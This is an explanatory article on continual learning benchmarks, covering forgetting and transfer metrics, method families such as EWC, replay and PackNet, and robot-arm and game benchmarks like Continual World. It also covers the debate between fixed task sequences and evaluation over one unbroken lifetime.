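# Continual learning benchmarks for agents and the limits of fixed task sequences

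## How a learning agent is tested on a sequence of tasks

Continual learning, also called lifelong or incremental learning, is a machine-learning system's ability to learn from new tasks or changing data without losing what it already knows. Researchers measure it with benchmarks that give a system tasks one after another and score what it learns, keeps and reuses. The oldest benchmarks test small image classifiers. Others test reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, and most benchmarks from 2026 test agents built on large language models.

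Anyone deploying an agent wants to know beforehand how well it will adapt to tasks that nobody listed in advance. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent whose underlying model never changed kept a memory of verdicts on its work and of corrections that arrived afterwards. With Mistral Large as the model, its success rate on a single attempt was 2.6 times that of a comparison agent that looked things up in an unchanging store, and it solved 22 of 84 tasks that it had previously failed. How well these results predict its performance on future tasks depends on how closely the test resembles the work it will do once deployed.

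### Forgetting and plasticity

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training changes the weights to lower the error on the current examples. If a network learns task A and then trains only on task B, nothing keeps the weights near the values that suited A, and performance on A drops sharply. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small changes a network makes to learn a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen showed otherwise in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to a digit, then to add two, and a single round of training on the twos was enough to spoil its answers on the ones. The same network can learn both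 tasks when the examples are mixed together, so the loss is not due to a lack of capacity. Companies often avoid the problem by retraining the whole network from scratch on old and new data, which takes a lot of computation.

Freezing a network's weights prevents forgetting but also prevents learning. The ability to keep learning new things is called plasticity, the ability to retain old ones is called stability, and improving one usually reduces the other. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this trade-off in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* by training a network on one digit-recognition task and then on a second, with a penalty that kept every weight equally close to its old value. Performance on the first task declined much less than it did without the penalty, but the network could no longer learn the second task properly. Training itself can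 also reduce plasticity, and the 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues cites evidence that a network trained on one task after another can become substantially worse at learning anything new.

### Putting tasks in a row

In the usual design, the evaluator chooses a list of tasks, fixes their order and trains the learner on one at a time. This ordered list is called the task sequence, or stream. During task 3, the learner has no access to the data from tasks 1 and 2 except what its method has stored. After each task, the evaluator pauses training and tests the learner on all the tasks so far.

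Two standard sequences come from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five pairs, and each pair is a task. In *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) trained a network to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on. Without any protection for earlier learning, average accuracy on the first two pairs had fallen to chance (0.5 with two possible answers) by the end of the sequence.

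Permuted MNIST keeps all ten digits in every task but scrambles the pixels. For each task, researchers draw one random rearrangement of the pixel positions and apply it to every image, which makes the images look like noise to a person. The networks usually trained on it treat each pixel as a separate input and don't use information about which pixels are neighbours, so every scrambled version is as hard as the original and needs a different solution. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013) used the idea early on and compared it to learning Italian after Spanish, where the underlying structure is similar but the input comes in a different format. The analogy is loose, because Italian also resembles Spanish on the surface, while two random scramblings do not resemble each other. By 2022, according to *Three types of incremental learning*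 (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022), researchers had largely dropped permuted MNIST as too artificial, and sequences made by splitting an image collection by class had replaced it.

### The table of scores

Most early work reported only the average performance across all tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing the learner on every task in the sequence each time it finishes one. For $T$ tasks, the results form a $T \times T$ table in which the entry $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. Each column shows how accuracy on one task changes as training proceeds.

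The usual headline figure, average final accuracy, is the mean of the last row:

$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}$$

Forgetting compares the last row with what the learner could once do. In the definition that Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, introduced, it is the best earlier score on a task minus the final score, averaged over every task except the last:

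$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{i<T} R_{i,j} - R_{T,j}\right)$$

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had used a slightly different measure, backward transfer, which is the final score on a task minus the score right after training on it. The two measures can differ, as in Chaudhry and colleagues' example of a learner that scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on its first task after training on each of four tasks. Backward transfer shows a loss of 0.2. Chaudhry and colleagues' measure shows a loss of 0.3, because it also counts the 0.1 that the learner gained on the first task by learning the second and then lost.

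Forward transfer is the help, or harm, that earlier tasks give to a later one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato read it from the entries just above the diagonal of the table. They take the accuracy on a task immediately before the learner trains on it and subtract the accuracy $b_j$ of an untrained network:

$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(R_{j-1,j} - b_j\right)$$

If an untrained network scores 0.50 on task 3 and the learner scores 0.58 on it after tasks 1 and 2, then task 3 contributes 0.08.

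An invented example with three tasks shows why the extra figures are worth having. The table holds the scores of learner A.

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.95 | | |
| Task 2 | 0.70 | 0.94 | |
| Task 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

Learner A's average final accuracy is (0.40 + 0.55 + 0.97) / 3 = 0.64. It has lost 0.55 on task 1 and 0.39 on task 2, so its average forgetting is 0.47. Learner B scores 0.64 on every task at every test, so its average is also 0.64 and its forgetting is zero. Learner A learns each new task almost perfectly and then loses much of that accuracy, so it would suit somebody who needs an agent for whatever job comes next, while somebody who needs moderate competence on all three jobs at once would want B.

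When two learners have similar average accuracy, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato advise choosing the one with higher backward and forward transfer. On backward transfer, that advice favours B, which may have learned nothing since the first test. Chaudhry and colleagues' measure of intransigence detects this failure. It is the accuracy that a model trained on all the data together reaches on the newest task, minus the learner's accuracy on that task. If the jointly trained model scores 0.96 on task 3, intransigence is 0.32 for B and −0.01 for A. Forgetting and intransigence need to be reported together, since a learner can reduce either one to zero by doing badly on the other.

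Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found this pattern when they trained a plain network on 20 tasks of rotated digits. With one pass through each task's data, average accuracy was 0.53 and backward transfer was −0.08. With five passes, average accuracy fell to 0.43 and backward transfer to −0.40. These figures imply that the network's accuracy on a task just after learning it was about 0.61 with one pass and about 0.81 with five. The extra training helped the network learn each task much better but lowered its average accuracy at the end of the sequence.

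### Two reference points

An average of 0.64 is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers generally train two extra models for comparison. One trains on the tasks in order with no protection against forgetting, and any continual learning method ought to beat its score. The other trains on the data from all the tasks at once, which a continual learner isn't allowed to do, and a good method might approach its score.

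In the 2022 comparison, van de Ven and colleagues ran split MNIST in three test conditions, which differ in whether the network gets a task label (which task it faces) and, if not, whether it must infer the task. In the hardest condition, where the network must choose among all ten digits, plain sequential training ended at 19.9% and joint training at 98.2%. A network that recognised only the last two digits it had studied would score about 20%. On split CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes divided into ten tasks, the corresponding figures were 7.7% and 49.8%. A score of 40% would therefore be strong on split CIFAR-100 but poor on split MNIST.

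### Three families of methods

*A continual learning survey* (2019) sorts methods into three families by where they store information about old tasks. *SPARS* (2026) uses essentially the same grouping and adds a fourth category for methods that combine these approaches, though finer divisions exist.

Regularisation methods keep that knowledge in the weights and penalise changes to the ones that mattered. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced as the cure for the over-rigid penalty described above. After task A, EWC estimates how much each weight matters to performance on A, using a quantity from statistics called the Fisher information. While the network trains on task B, it minimises

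$$\text{error on B} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $a_i$ is its value at the end of task A, $F_i$ is its estimated importance and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, stiff for important weights and slack for the rest. The method of Zenke and colleagues works in the same way but adds up each weight's importance during training instead of computing it afterwards. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated EWC on permuted and rotated digits in a paper with the same title as the original, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They found much less forgetting than with plain training but slightly slower learning of new tasks, a mild form of the stability-plasticity trade-off.

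Replay methods mix stored images from earlier tasks, or images from a generator trained to imitate them, into the learner's current training. A small store can be effective because keeping a skill takes less training than acquiring it, which weakens Kirkpatrick and colleagues' objection that the store has to grow with the number of tasks. In van de Ven and colleagues' comparison, simple replay with 100 stored examples per class reached 88.8% on split MNIST in the ten-digit condition and 37.6% on split CIFAR-100. These results cover nearly nine tenths of the distance between the two reference points on MNIST and about seven tenths on CIFAR-100.

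The third family gives each task its own part of the system, which may be an output layer, a subset of units that switch on only for that task, or an entire network. Fully separate networks make forgetting impossible. The drawbacks of this family are that something must tell the system which parts to use, and tasks that share no parts cannot help each other.

### From classifiers to agents

The scheme carries over to reinforcement learning with few changes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose ten Atari games at a time, at random, from those their learning algorithm could play at human level or better. The agent played each game for long stretches, in random order, and could return to a game several times. At regular intervals the researchers switched off learning and tested the agent on all ten games. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or above, then added the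 scores. With ordinary training the total never passed 1, because the agent could not retain more than one game at a time. With EWC the agent learned to play several. It also replayed recent experience from a separate store for each game and had a few game-specific parameters, so it drew on all three families of methods, and the penalty alone does not explain the result.

Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, built a sequence for a simulated robot arm. It has ten manipulation tasks, such as hammering and closing a window, which the agent goes through twice, with a million steps of practice each time. The success rate on each task takes the place of accuracy. Average performance and forgetting follow the definitions for classifiers closely, but forward transfer changes its meaning. Wołczyk and colleagues compare the agent's learning curve on a task with that of an agent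 learning the same task from scratch:

$$FT_i = \frac{AUC_i - AUC_i^b}{1 - AUC_i^b}$$

$AUC_i$ is the average success rate over the million steps of training on task $i$, and $AUC_i^b$ is the same average for the fresh agent. If the fresh agent averages 0.5 and the experienced one 0.6, forward transfer is 0.2. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure what a learner can do on a task before any training on it, whereas Wołczyk and colleagues measure how quickly it learns once training starts, which is closer to what people usually mean by adapting. Wołczyk and colleagues also found that many existing methods limited forgetting fairly well, but at the expense of forward transfer.

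Language-model agents differ more deeply, because in most of these tests the weights never change. What changes is the material around the model. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark from a group calling itself the CLE Team, puts both kinds of learning into one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

The weights are $\theta$, the experience is $e$, and $s$ is everything the system stores outside the weights. A classifier that trains with EWC mainly changes $\theta$. For an agent with frozen weights, $\theta_{n+1}$ equals $\theta_n$, so the agent can learn only by changing $s$. In such an agent, $s$ may be the running conversation, which the model uses through in-context learning (using earlier material in its input with no change to its weights). It may also be an agent memory system, which is software that saves notes, skills or past interactions and puts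 them back into the input later.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 40 questions in a row about a database whose tables and columns have deliberately obscure names. An agent that works out the naming scheme early can answer later questions with fewer queries, until a migration halfway through makes some of its knowledge out of date. The control is a stateless run, in which the same system answers each question with nothing carried over from earlier ones. Asawa and colleagues call the difference in reward between the stateful and stateless runs "gain". *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) makes the same comparison on research tasks, between an agent that keeps its session and files throughout and one that gets a new session and an empty workspace for every task. A stateless run is only a loose counterpart of plain sequential training,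 because it carries nothing between tasks and so has nothing to forget.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) keeps the table of scores but gives a row to each memory update instead of each round of training. Scores in a column may fall even when no information has been lost. Newer notes can crowd an intact note out of the search results, so that it no longer reaches the model. The paper calls this functional forgetting. A note may also reach the model without affecting what the agent does.

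Some of these benchmarks report a final-performance figure, which, like an average, doesn't separate what an agent learned during the sequence from what its model could already do. *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of model and agent software on the same sequence of 120 professional tasks. Each task has five levels, and passing one unlocks the next. The best combination as of October 2026, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels. An agent that fails the first level of a task loses all five, so its score depends partly on what the model could do before the sequence began.

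### What a fixed sequence assumes

Across classifiers, robot arms and language-model agents, the design rests on four assumptions about the world in which the learner will later work.

- Boundaries between tasks are known. EWC computes its importance estimates at each switch of task, and the method of Zenke and colleagues updates its reference weights at the same moment. Without a signal that one task has ended, neither method in its basic form has a time to act. In the alternative that the field calls task-free learning, one task fades gradually into the next.
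- The list of tasks is closed. The table of scores needs a test for each column, so the evaluator must have every task in hand before the run begins. Knowing the length of the list can also help the method. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato note that with a known number of tasks one can simply divide the memory equally among them.
- One order stands in for all the others. Wołczyk and colleagues chose theirs so that the amount of transfer between tasks would vary, and checked an alternative order, which did not alter their findings. Asawa and colleagues average five runs whose order may differ. In *Continual Learning Exam* every system meets the tasks in the same order.
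- The evaluator can reset things. Between the tasks of split MNIST, Zenke and colleagues cleared the running state of the training algorithm, while on permuted MNIST they got better results by keeping it. Evaluators also start each method afresh, switch learning off for tests and run the whole sequence again with another random seed. An agent in continuous use gets one run, and the tests it faces are the work itself.

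## The case for fixed task sequences

The case for fixed task sequences rests on experimental control. Researchers who use them mostly accept that real work does not arrive in this form. Van de Ven and colleagues (2022) use the design throughout their comparison because it lets them study each difficulty in isolation, though they write that it reflects real-world change poorly. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) want to test agents over one uninterrupted lifetime, but they grant that a finite list of separate tasks makes controlled study tractable.

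Two laboratories can compare their methods only if both give the learner the same tasks and the same amount of training, and score it the same way. Tomilin, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *COOM*, a benchmark built on the video game Doom, complain that popular simulators such as DeepMind Lab offer many environments but no set sequence and no standard metrics. Each group then picks tasks by hand, which makes the results hard to compare. Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas (2025), in *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks*, also name reproducible research as an aim of their video-game scenarios.

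A fixed sequence also makes forgetting and transfer easy to measure, because the evaluator knows exactly when training on each task starts and stops. When tasks change gradually, there is no agreed point at which to test what the agent has just learned.

Fixing the number of tasks and the training time for each also limits in advance how much training an experiment needs. A reinforcement-learning agent has to generate its own data by acting, and it must finish each task before starting the next. Wołczyk and colleagues note that a sequence of ten Atari games typically takes 100 million steps or more, and that a benchmark made from a StarCraft campaign often needs more than a billion frames.

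### How Continual World works

Continual World, the robot-arm benchmark from 2021, applies this reasoning. Wołczyk and colleagues chose its ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated arm, after excluding those that were too easy or too hard to learn in a million steps. In order, the agent hammers, pushes an object around a wall, closes a faucet, pushes an object back, pulls something with a stick, presses a handle from the side, pushes an object, places one on a shelf, closes a window and unplugs a peg. This sequence is called CW10, and CW20 runs through it twice.

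At each step the agent receives 12 numbers giving the positions of the gripper, one or two objects and the goal. It outputs four numbers, three to move the hand and one for the gripper. An attempt lasts 200 steps, starts with the objects in random places and succeeds if the relevant object gets close enough to its goal.

The agent learns with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. An actor network chooses the actions, and a critic network, needed only during training, estimates how much reward will follow. The algorithm stores the agent's experience in a buffer and learns from samples of it. When the task changes, the evaluator empties the buffer, and the agent acts at random for the first 10,000 steps of the new task.

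The agent always has the task label. Each task has its own output layer, or head, and the evaluator switches to the right one during training and testing. The methods also receive the total number of tasks at the start.

Wołczyk and colleagues report average performance, forgetting (measured from the end of each task's training) and forward transfer, which they treat as the main goal. To estimate how much transfer they could reasonably expect, they trained agents on every pair of tasks in sequence and measured how much the first task sped up learning the second. They then calculated the average transfer for an agent that started each new task from the most helpful earlier one. For CW20 this average is 0.46, though an agent that combined several earlier skills could do better.

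One run of CW20 takes about 100 hours on an eight-core machine without a GPU. This is little enough compute that the team could run most methods with 20 random seeds, and they ran more than 45,000 experiments over the whole project.

### Little forgetting, little transfer

The main comparison covers plain sequential training, which Wołczyk and colleagues call fine-tuning, and seven continual learning methods. Four of these penalise changes to the weights. L2 protects all weights equally, while EWC, MAS and VCL estimate in different ways which weights matter. PackNet reserves a small share of the weights for each task (5% in CW20), freezes them and leaves the rest free for later tasks. Perfect Memory stores all past experience and keeps training on it. A-GEM stores some past experience and corrects any update that conflicts with it. The team also trained an agent on all ten tasks at once as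 a reference.

| Method | Average performance | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| L2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| MAS | 0.51 | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| VCL | 0.48 | 0.01 | −0.49 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Joint training | 0.51 | | |
| Joint training, rewards rescaled | 0.65 | | |

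All four penalties nearly eliminated forgetting, but agents using them learned new tasks more slowly than an agent starting from scratch. Fine-tuning learned new tasks fastest and forgot almost everything. Only PackNet combined retention with positive transfer, and its transfer of 0.19 was well under half of the 0.46 that Wołczyk and colleagues had calculated. PackNet also beat joint training, so joint training is not the upper bound in reinforcement learning that it usually is for classifiers. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that the ten tasks' different reward scales interfere when an agent learns them together.

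Forward transfer was lower on the second pass through the ten tasks, even though both methods had already trained on every task. It fell from 0.32 to 0.08 for fine-tuning and from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet.

A controlled design let the team look for causes of poor transfer. In one experiment, it trained an agent on the same task twice, which should give excellent transfer, but the average was only 0.38. Giving both rounds the same output head made no difference. Transfer rose to 0.58 when the team also kept the stored experience instead of emptying the buffer, and to 0.61 when it skipped the random actions at the start of the second round. Some of the poor transfer therefore came from what the evaluator does between tasks.

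Another experiment used eight short sequences of three tasks, A, B and C, chosen so that A helps with C much more than B does. An agent that went straight from A to C had an average transfer of 0.57. With B in between, transfer was 0.40 for fine-tuning, 0.19 for PackNet and 0.08 for EWC. An agent that kept and used everything it learned from A should have lost no transfer when B was added. Forgetting is therefore a problem even if the agent never returns to the old tasks, because old skills can speed up new learning. PackNet and EWC both protect against forgetting, but they did worse than fine-tuning here.

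### What happened when the order changed

Wołczyk and colleagues tested whether the ranking in the table depends on the order of the tasks by running three methods on CW10 and on two random reorderings of it, with all settings unchanged. The table gives average performance, with forward transfer in brackets.

| Order | Fine-tuning | EWC | PackNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.10 (0.32) | 0.66 (0.02) | 0.87 (0.38) |
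| First random order | 0.10 (0.18) | 0.46 (−0.45) | 0.82 (0.25) |
| Second random order | 0.10 (0.22) | 0.48 (−0.54) | 0.84 (0.30) |

PackNet came first, EWC second and fine-tuning last each time, and Wołczyk and colleagues conclude that the ranking holds. They also note that EWC's forward transfer varied substantially. EWC's forgetting barely changed (0.03, 0.02 and 0.05), so its 0.2 drop came from learning the tasks less well initially. Some of that drop may have occurred because the penalty strength happened to suit the standard order.

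The test supports the claim that changing the task order need not reverse the ranking of methods that are far apart. Fine-tuning and PackNet differ by more than 0.7, and no plausible effect of order would close that gap. But order alone moved EWC by 0.2, so a lead of 0.1 on one sequence would be weak evidence that a method is better. The test covers only three methods and three orders, and all the tasks use one robot arm.

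Wołczyk and colleagues ran a larger test, with all eight methods on 20 random orders of the same ten tasks, and call the outcome qualitatively similar. The top two and bottom three methods keep their places, but L2 moves from fifth to third. MAS clearly led L2 on the standard order, 0.59 to 0.48, but the two are level over the 20 orders, at 0.41 and 0.42. Every method also scores lower on average than it did on the standard order, which suggests that the standard order is fairly easy.

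Tomilin and colleagues kept a fixed task order in COOM because random orders would require many more trials for consistent results. They explain that most methods depend heavily on what the network learns from the first task, and that some pairs of tasks transfer much better than others. This sensitivity to order is a good reason to fix the order when money is short, but also to distrust results from a single order.

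Evaluators can keep the control that a fixed sequence provides, and reduce the risk that results depend on one order, by fixing several orders. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating the software that plans a self-driving car's route, requires a forward order, a reverse order and a third that does not mirror either. Anyone reporting a result must also run at least two random seeds on the forward order and either use the standard number of training updates or state their own.

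### What later benchmarks changed

The 2021 Continual World figures describe small networks trained from scratch with one algorithm. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a new method on it that first trains a separate teacher for each task and then has a single student imitate recorded demonstrations. Results on a shared task sequence are comparable only if the learners also get the same help, and this student learns from experts that are already trained. Its success rate is therefore not directly comparable with the 2021 table, even on identical tasks.

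Other groups kept the fixed sequence and changed what was in it. *CORA* (2021) also reduced the computation needed to measure transfer. Training a fresh agent on every task for comparison roughly doubles the computation, so *CORA* instead compares the agent's score on a task before training on it with a random agent's score. This is close to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure for classifiers, and it misses cases where an agent starts badly on a task but learns it fast.

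*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) goes further in isolating causes. Of its 130 robot tasks, one set varies only the positions of objects, another only the objects and a third only the goals, while the remaining 100 tasks mix everything. The robot learns from 50 human demonstrations per task instead of from rewards. EWC scored below plain fine-tuning on all four sequences tested, for example 0.06 against 0.22 when only the goals changed, so its large advantage over fine-tuning in Continual World did not carry over. The score counts quick learning as well as retention, which helps fine-tuning, but EWC also forgot a great deal. Results also varied across five task orders, significantly so for PackNet.

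In COOM the agent sees the game as first-person pixel images, and in some sequences the goal changes sharply between tasks, from hunting enemies to hiding from them. L2 scored higher than EWC on all five sequences that Tomilin and colleagues report, whereas EWC scored well above L2 in Continual World.

*MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025) shows that a fixed task sequence can be long. Its agents cooperate to cook and deliver soup in a simulated kitchen, and a program generates as many different kitchens as the evaluator wants. Recording the random seed lets other laboratories reproduce the same sequence. The simulation is fast enough to make 100 tasks possible in a few hours on one graphics processor. The paper compares EWC with Online EWC, a variant that gradually reduces the importance of weights that mattered long ago, on a scale where 1 equals the best that a single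 cook could do.

| Method | 10 kitchens | 100 kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 1.60 | 0.23 |
| Online EWC | 1.55 | 1.45 |

The two methods perform about the same over ten kitchens, but over 100, ordinary EWC accumulates so many penalties that the network can hardly learn any more. Wołczyk and colleagues had tried a sequence of 30 tasks and found that the ranking of their methods did not change, but they warned that it would take much longer sequences to expose the limits of existing algorithms.

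Wołczyk and colleagues had found that EWC did much better when its penalty applied only to the actor and not to the critic, but penalising the critic as well improved EWC in MEAL. A controlled experiment can reliably identify a cause within one benchmark, but that cause may work differently in another.

PackNet's results are the best evidence that a finding from one fixed sequence can hold on other benchmarks. It had the highest average score in COOM, the highest at all three difficulty levels in MEAL and the highest among the continual learning methods on three of the four sequences in *LIBERO*. But in all three benchmarks the agent receives the identity of its current task, which PackNet needs to select the right weights, so their agreement doesn't show how PackNet would do without that information. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that no single benchmark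 is ideal, because each one covers different aspects of the problem.

### Does failure on a tidy sequence rule a method out?

One objection to fixed sequences is that they only measure how well a method handles a simplified problem. Meinert and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, actions can have irreversible consequences, rewards may come late, and nobody can list future goals in advance. Defenders can reply that a fixed sequence can still rule methods out. If a method cannot retain ten skills when the evaluator tells it which one to use, it has little chance in settings where it must work that out itself.

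Failure on a fixed task sequence predicts failure in a harder setting when the same cause would be present there. Fine-tuning, for example, causes forgetting because new training overwrites old weights, and removing the task labels would not protect those weights.

The reply fails when a method scores poorly because of the particular sequence. Perfect Memory scored 0.12 on CW20 against PackNet's 0.80, so anyone using Continual World to eliminate methods would have dropped it. On COOM's two four-task sequences it scored 0.89 both times, while PackNet scored 0.92 and 0.87. COOM averages success over the whole run and these sequences are short, so the comparison with PackNet matters more than the raw figures. A-GEM also did badly in Continual World, scoring 0.07 against 0.60 for EWC, but in MEAL it did about as well as EWC at every level of difficulty.

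Some methods would do badly in Continual World because it lacks the conditions they were designed for. For example, a method might infer which task it faces from its observations. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the 12 numbers their agent receives do not contain enough information for this, but a robot with a camera might do it easily. A method that discards old skills to make room for new ones would also score lower, because the final score counts all tasks equally, even though discarding them would do no harm in a job where old tasks never return. In the main comparison, fine-tuning had the lowest average performance but the highest forward transfer.

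To rule out a method fairly, a researcher has to know why it failed. Wołczyk and colleagues tried many settings for A-GEM without success and could only guess why. They suggested that constraining the critic might do harm, or that the training signal in reinforcement learning might be too noisy for A-GEM. Neither guess is enough to predict how the method would do on a different robot.

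## The case for testing over one unbroken lifetime

Some researchers would drop the task list and evaluate a continual learner on a single stream of experience, in which nobody announces a new task, the environment never resets, and there is no final test after which learning can stop. A household robot works under roughly these conditions, since nobody tells it when the "kitchen task" has ended and a vase it breaks stays broken.

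### Problems whose best agents never stop learning

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call a reinforcement-learning problem continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. To make "stop learning" precise, they first fix a set of behaviours that the agent can switch between, which they call a basis. For a neural network of a given size, the basis has one member for each possible setting of the weights. A learning rule, such as gradient descent, picks a member after each new experience. An agent has stopped learning if, from some moment on, it acts for ever as a single member of the basis would. Given an environment $e$, a performance measure $v$, a set of available agents $\Lambda$ and a basis $\Lambda_B$, the problem is continual if

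$$\text{every } \lambda^* \in \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} v(\lambda, e) \text{ never settles on a member of } \Lambda_B$$

Their small example uses ten grid worlds. The grids share the same squares and moves, but walls and rewards lie in different places, so each grid has its own best behaviour. At every step there is a 0.001 chance that the active grid changes. The agent sees which square it is on, but not which grid. It learns by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(o,a)$ of the reward that follows from taking action $a$ on square $o$, and moves that estimate towards each new result:

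$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha\,\big(\text{new result} - Q(o,a)\big)$$

Abel and colleagues compared an agent that keeps its step size $\alpha$ at 0.1 with one that gradually shrinks it to zero. An agent that settles on one behaviour will be wrong as soon as the grid changes. After a change, 22 updates close about 90% of the gap between an old estimate and a new, steady result when $\alpha = 0.1$, but only about 2% when $\alpha = 0.001$. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more reward, a result that Abel and colleagues themselves call unsurprising.

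Under the same definition, a classification problem is not continual if one fixed classifier is the best possible for the whole stream. Split MNIST nearly fails this test, because a network trained on all ten digits together has little left to learn.

However, whether a problem counts as continual depends on the basis. If the basis for the grid problem also included a behaviour that works out the active grid from recent rewards and acts accordingly, an agent could settle on that behaviour permanently, and the same ten grids would no longer be a continual problem. The learning rule matters in the same way. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of agents that keep learning after deployment, gives the example of a learner that adjusts its own step size but never lets it reach zero, so it never settles and counts as a continual learner. Abel and colleagues reply that designers cannot choose the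 basis freely, because memory and computation limit which behaviours they can build.

### A world larger than the agent

The ten grids require continual learning because something outside the agent keeps changing. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's "big world hypothesis" gives a reason to keep learning even when the world's rules stay the same. Amii, an Alberta research institute, summarises the hypothesis in a note on a 2023 talk by Javed. It holds that on many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent could not represent the best behaviour even with unlimited data.

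A delivery robot might have room in memory for a map of only ten streets in a city of a thousand. No single map will serve it everywhere, so its best plan is to keep replacing the streets it has left with the ones it is entering. It should therefore never stop learning, even though the city never changes. In Abel and colleagues' terms, the basis contains only ten-street maps, and none of them is the best. Javed concludes that the promising algorithms for such worlds are those that learn continually with little computation, and that methods that work well when a network has capacity to spare can fail there.

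The argument depends on the world being too large for the agent to learn fully. If the robot had enough memory for all thousand streets, it could eventually stop learning. A test of continual learning therefore has to be one the agent cannot master. One way to ensure this is to let the environment use more computing resources than the agent, as Vincent (2026) suggests in *RL in Big Worlds*, a call for workshop papers.

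### What episodes take for granted

Most reinforcement-learning benchmarks divide experience into episodes, such as one game of Pong or one attempt to close a window, and reset the environment to a starting state after each. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is one of four conventions that reinforce one another and work against continual learning. The others are a mathematical model in which the agent can always return to earlier situations, the goal of producing a finished policy, and scoring that policy by its expected total reward. Estimating an expected total requires restarting many times from the same state, which is easy in Pong but impossible in most real situations. If a finished best policy exists, learning can end when the agent finds it, so a benchmark with such a policy gives continual learners little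 chance to show an advantage.

They would replace the division into training and testing with a running judgement in which all past experience is training and all future experience is the test. Their proposed measure is called hindsight rationality. At each moment $t$ that the agent reaches, the evaluator asks how much more reward it would have collected over the next stretch of time if it had changed its behaviour in some particular way, $\phi$, and averages the answers:

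$$\text{regret}(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\text{expected return from } t \text{ with } \phi \;-\; \text{expected return from } t \text{ without it}\big)$$

An agent is hindsight rational if this average goes to zero for every change in a chosen set. The measure needs no resets because the agent is judged only on situations it encountered.

Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge that regret cannot rank agents, which is a serious drawback for a benchmark. Agents end up in different situations, and each agent's regret is relative to its own situation. An agent that stays in a barren corner where no alternative would do better has no regret, while one that finds a rich area and exploits half of it has high regret but earns far more reward. Bowling and Elelimy accept that leaderboards may still have to use expected reward.

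### Three separate conditions

Meinert and colleagues turn the general view into a testing protocol with three conditions. This protocol is the first of ten "desiderata", or desirable properties, that they set out for continual reinforcement learning. The other nine describe what an agent should be able to do under the protocol, from keeping old abilities while gaining new ones within fixed limits on memory and computation to coordinating several plans at once. The researchers know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows all ten.

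- Nobody supplies task identities or boundaries. An identity helps the agent choose what to do, while a boundary tells its learning algorithm when to protect old knowledge. An ordinary request from a person is allowed, provided it does not act as a task label, and the agent may divide its experience into tasks by itself.
- The agent lives one lifetime without resets. A reset can refill used-up resources, undo damage or rescue the agent from a bad position. If the agent is not told about it, a perfectly stable world may look inconsistent, since an exhausted resource suddenly reappears.
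- The agent updates online, while it acts. The update may change its weights, its memory or some other internal state, as long as new evidence can still affect later behaviour.

None of these conditions implies the others. Meinert and colleagues give the example of 3RL, an agent whose recurrent network infers the current task from recent states, actions and rewards. It acts without task labels and learns as it goes, but its environments still reset. A frozen policy running forever in an undivided world meets the first two conditions but doesn't learn. An agent could also learn throughout a single life while its owner announces each new job, which would violate only the first condition. Continual World meets only the online condition.

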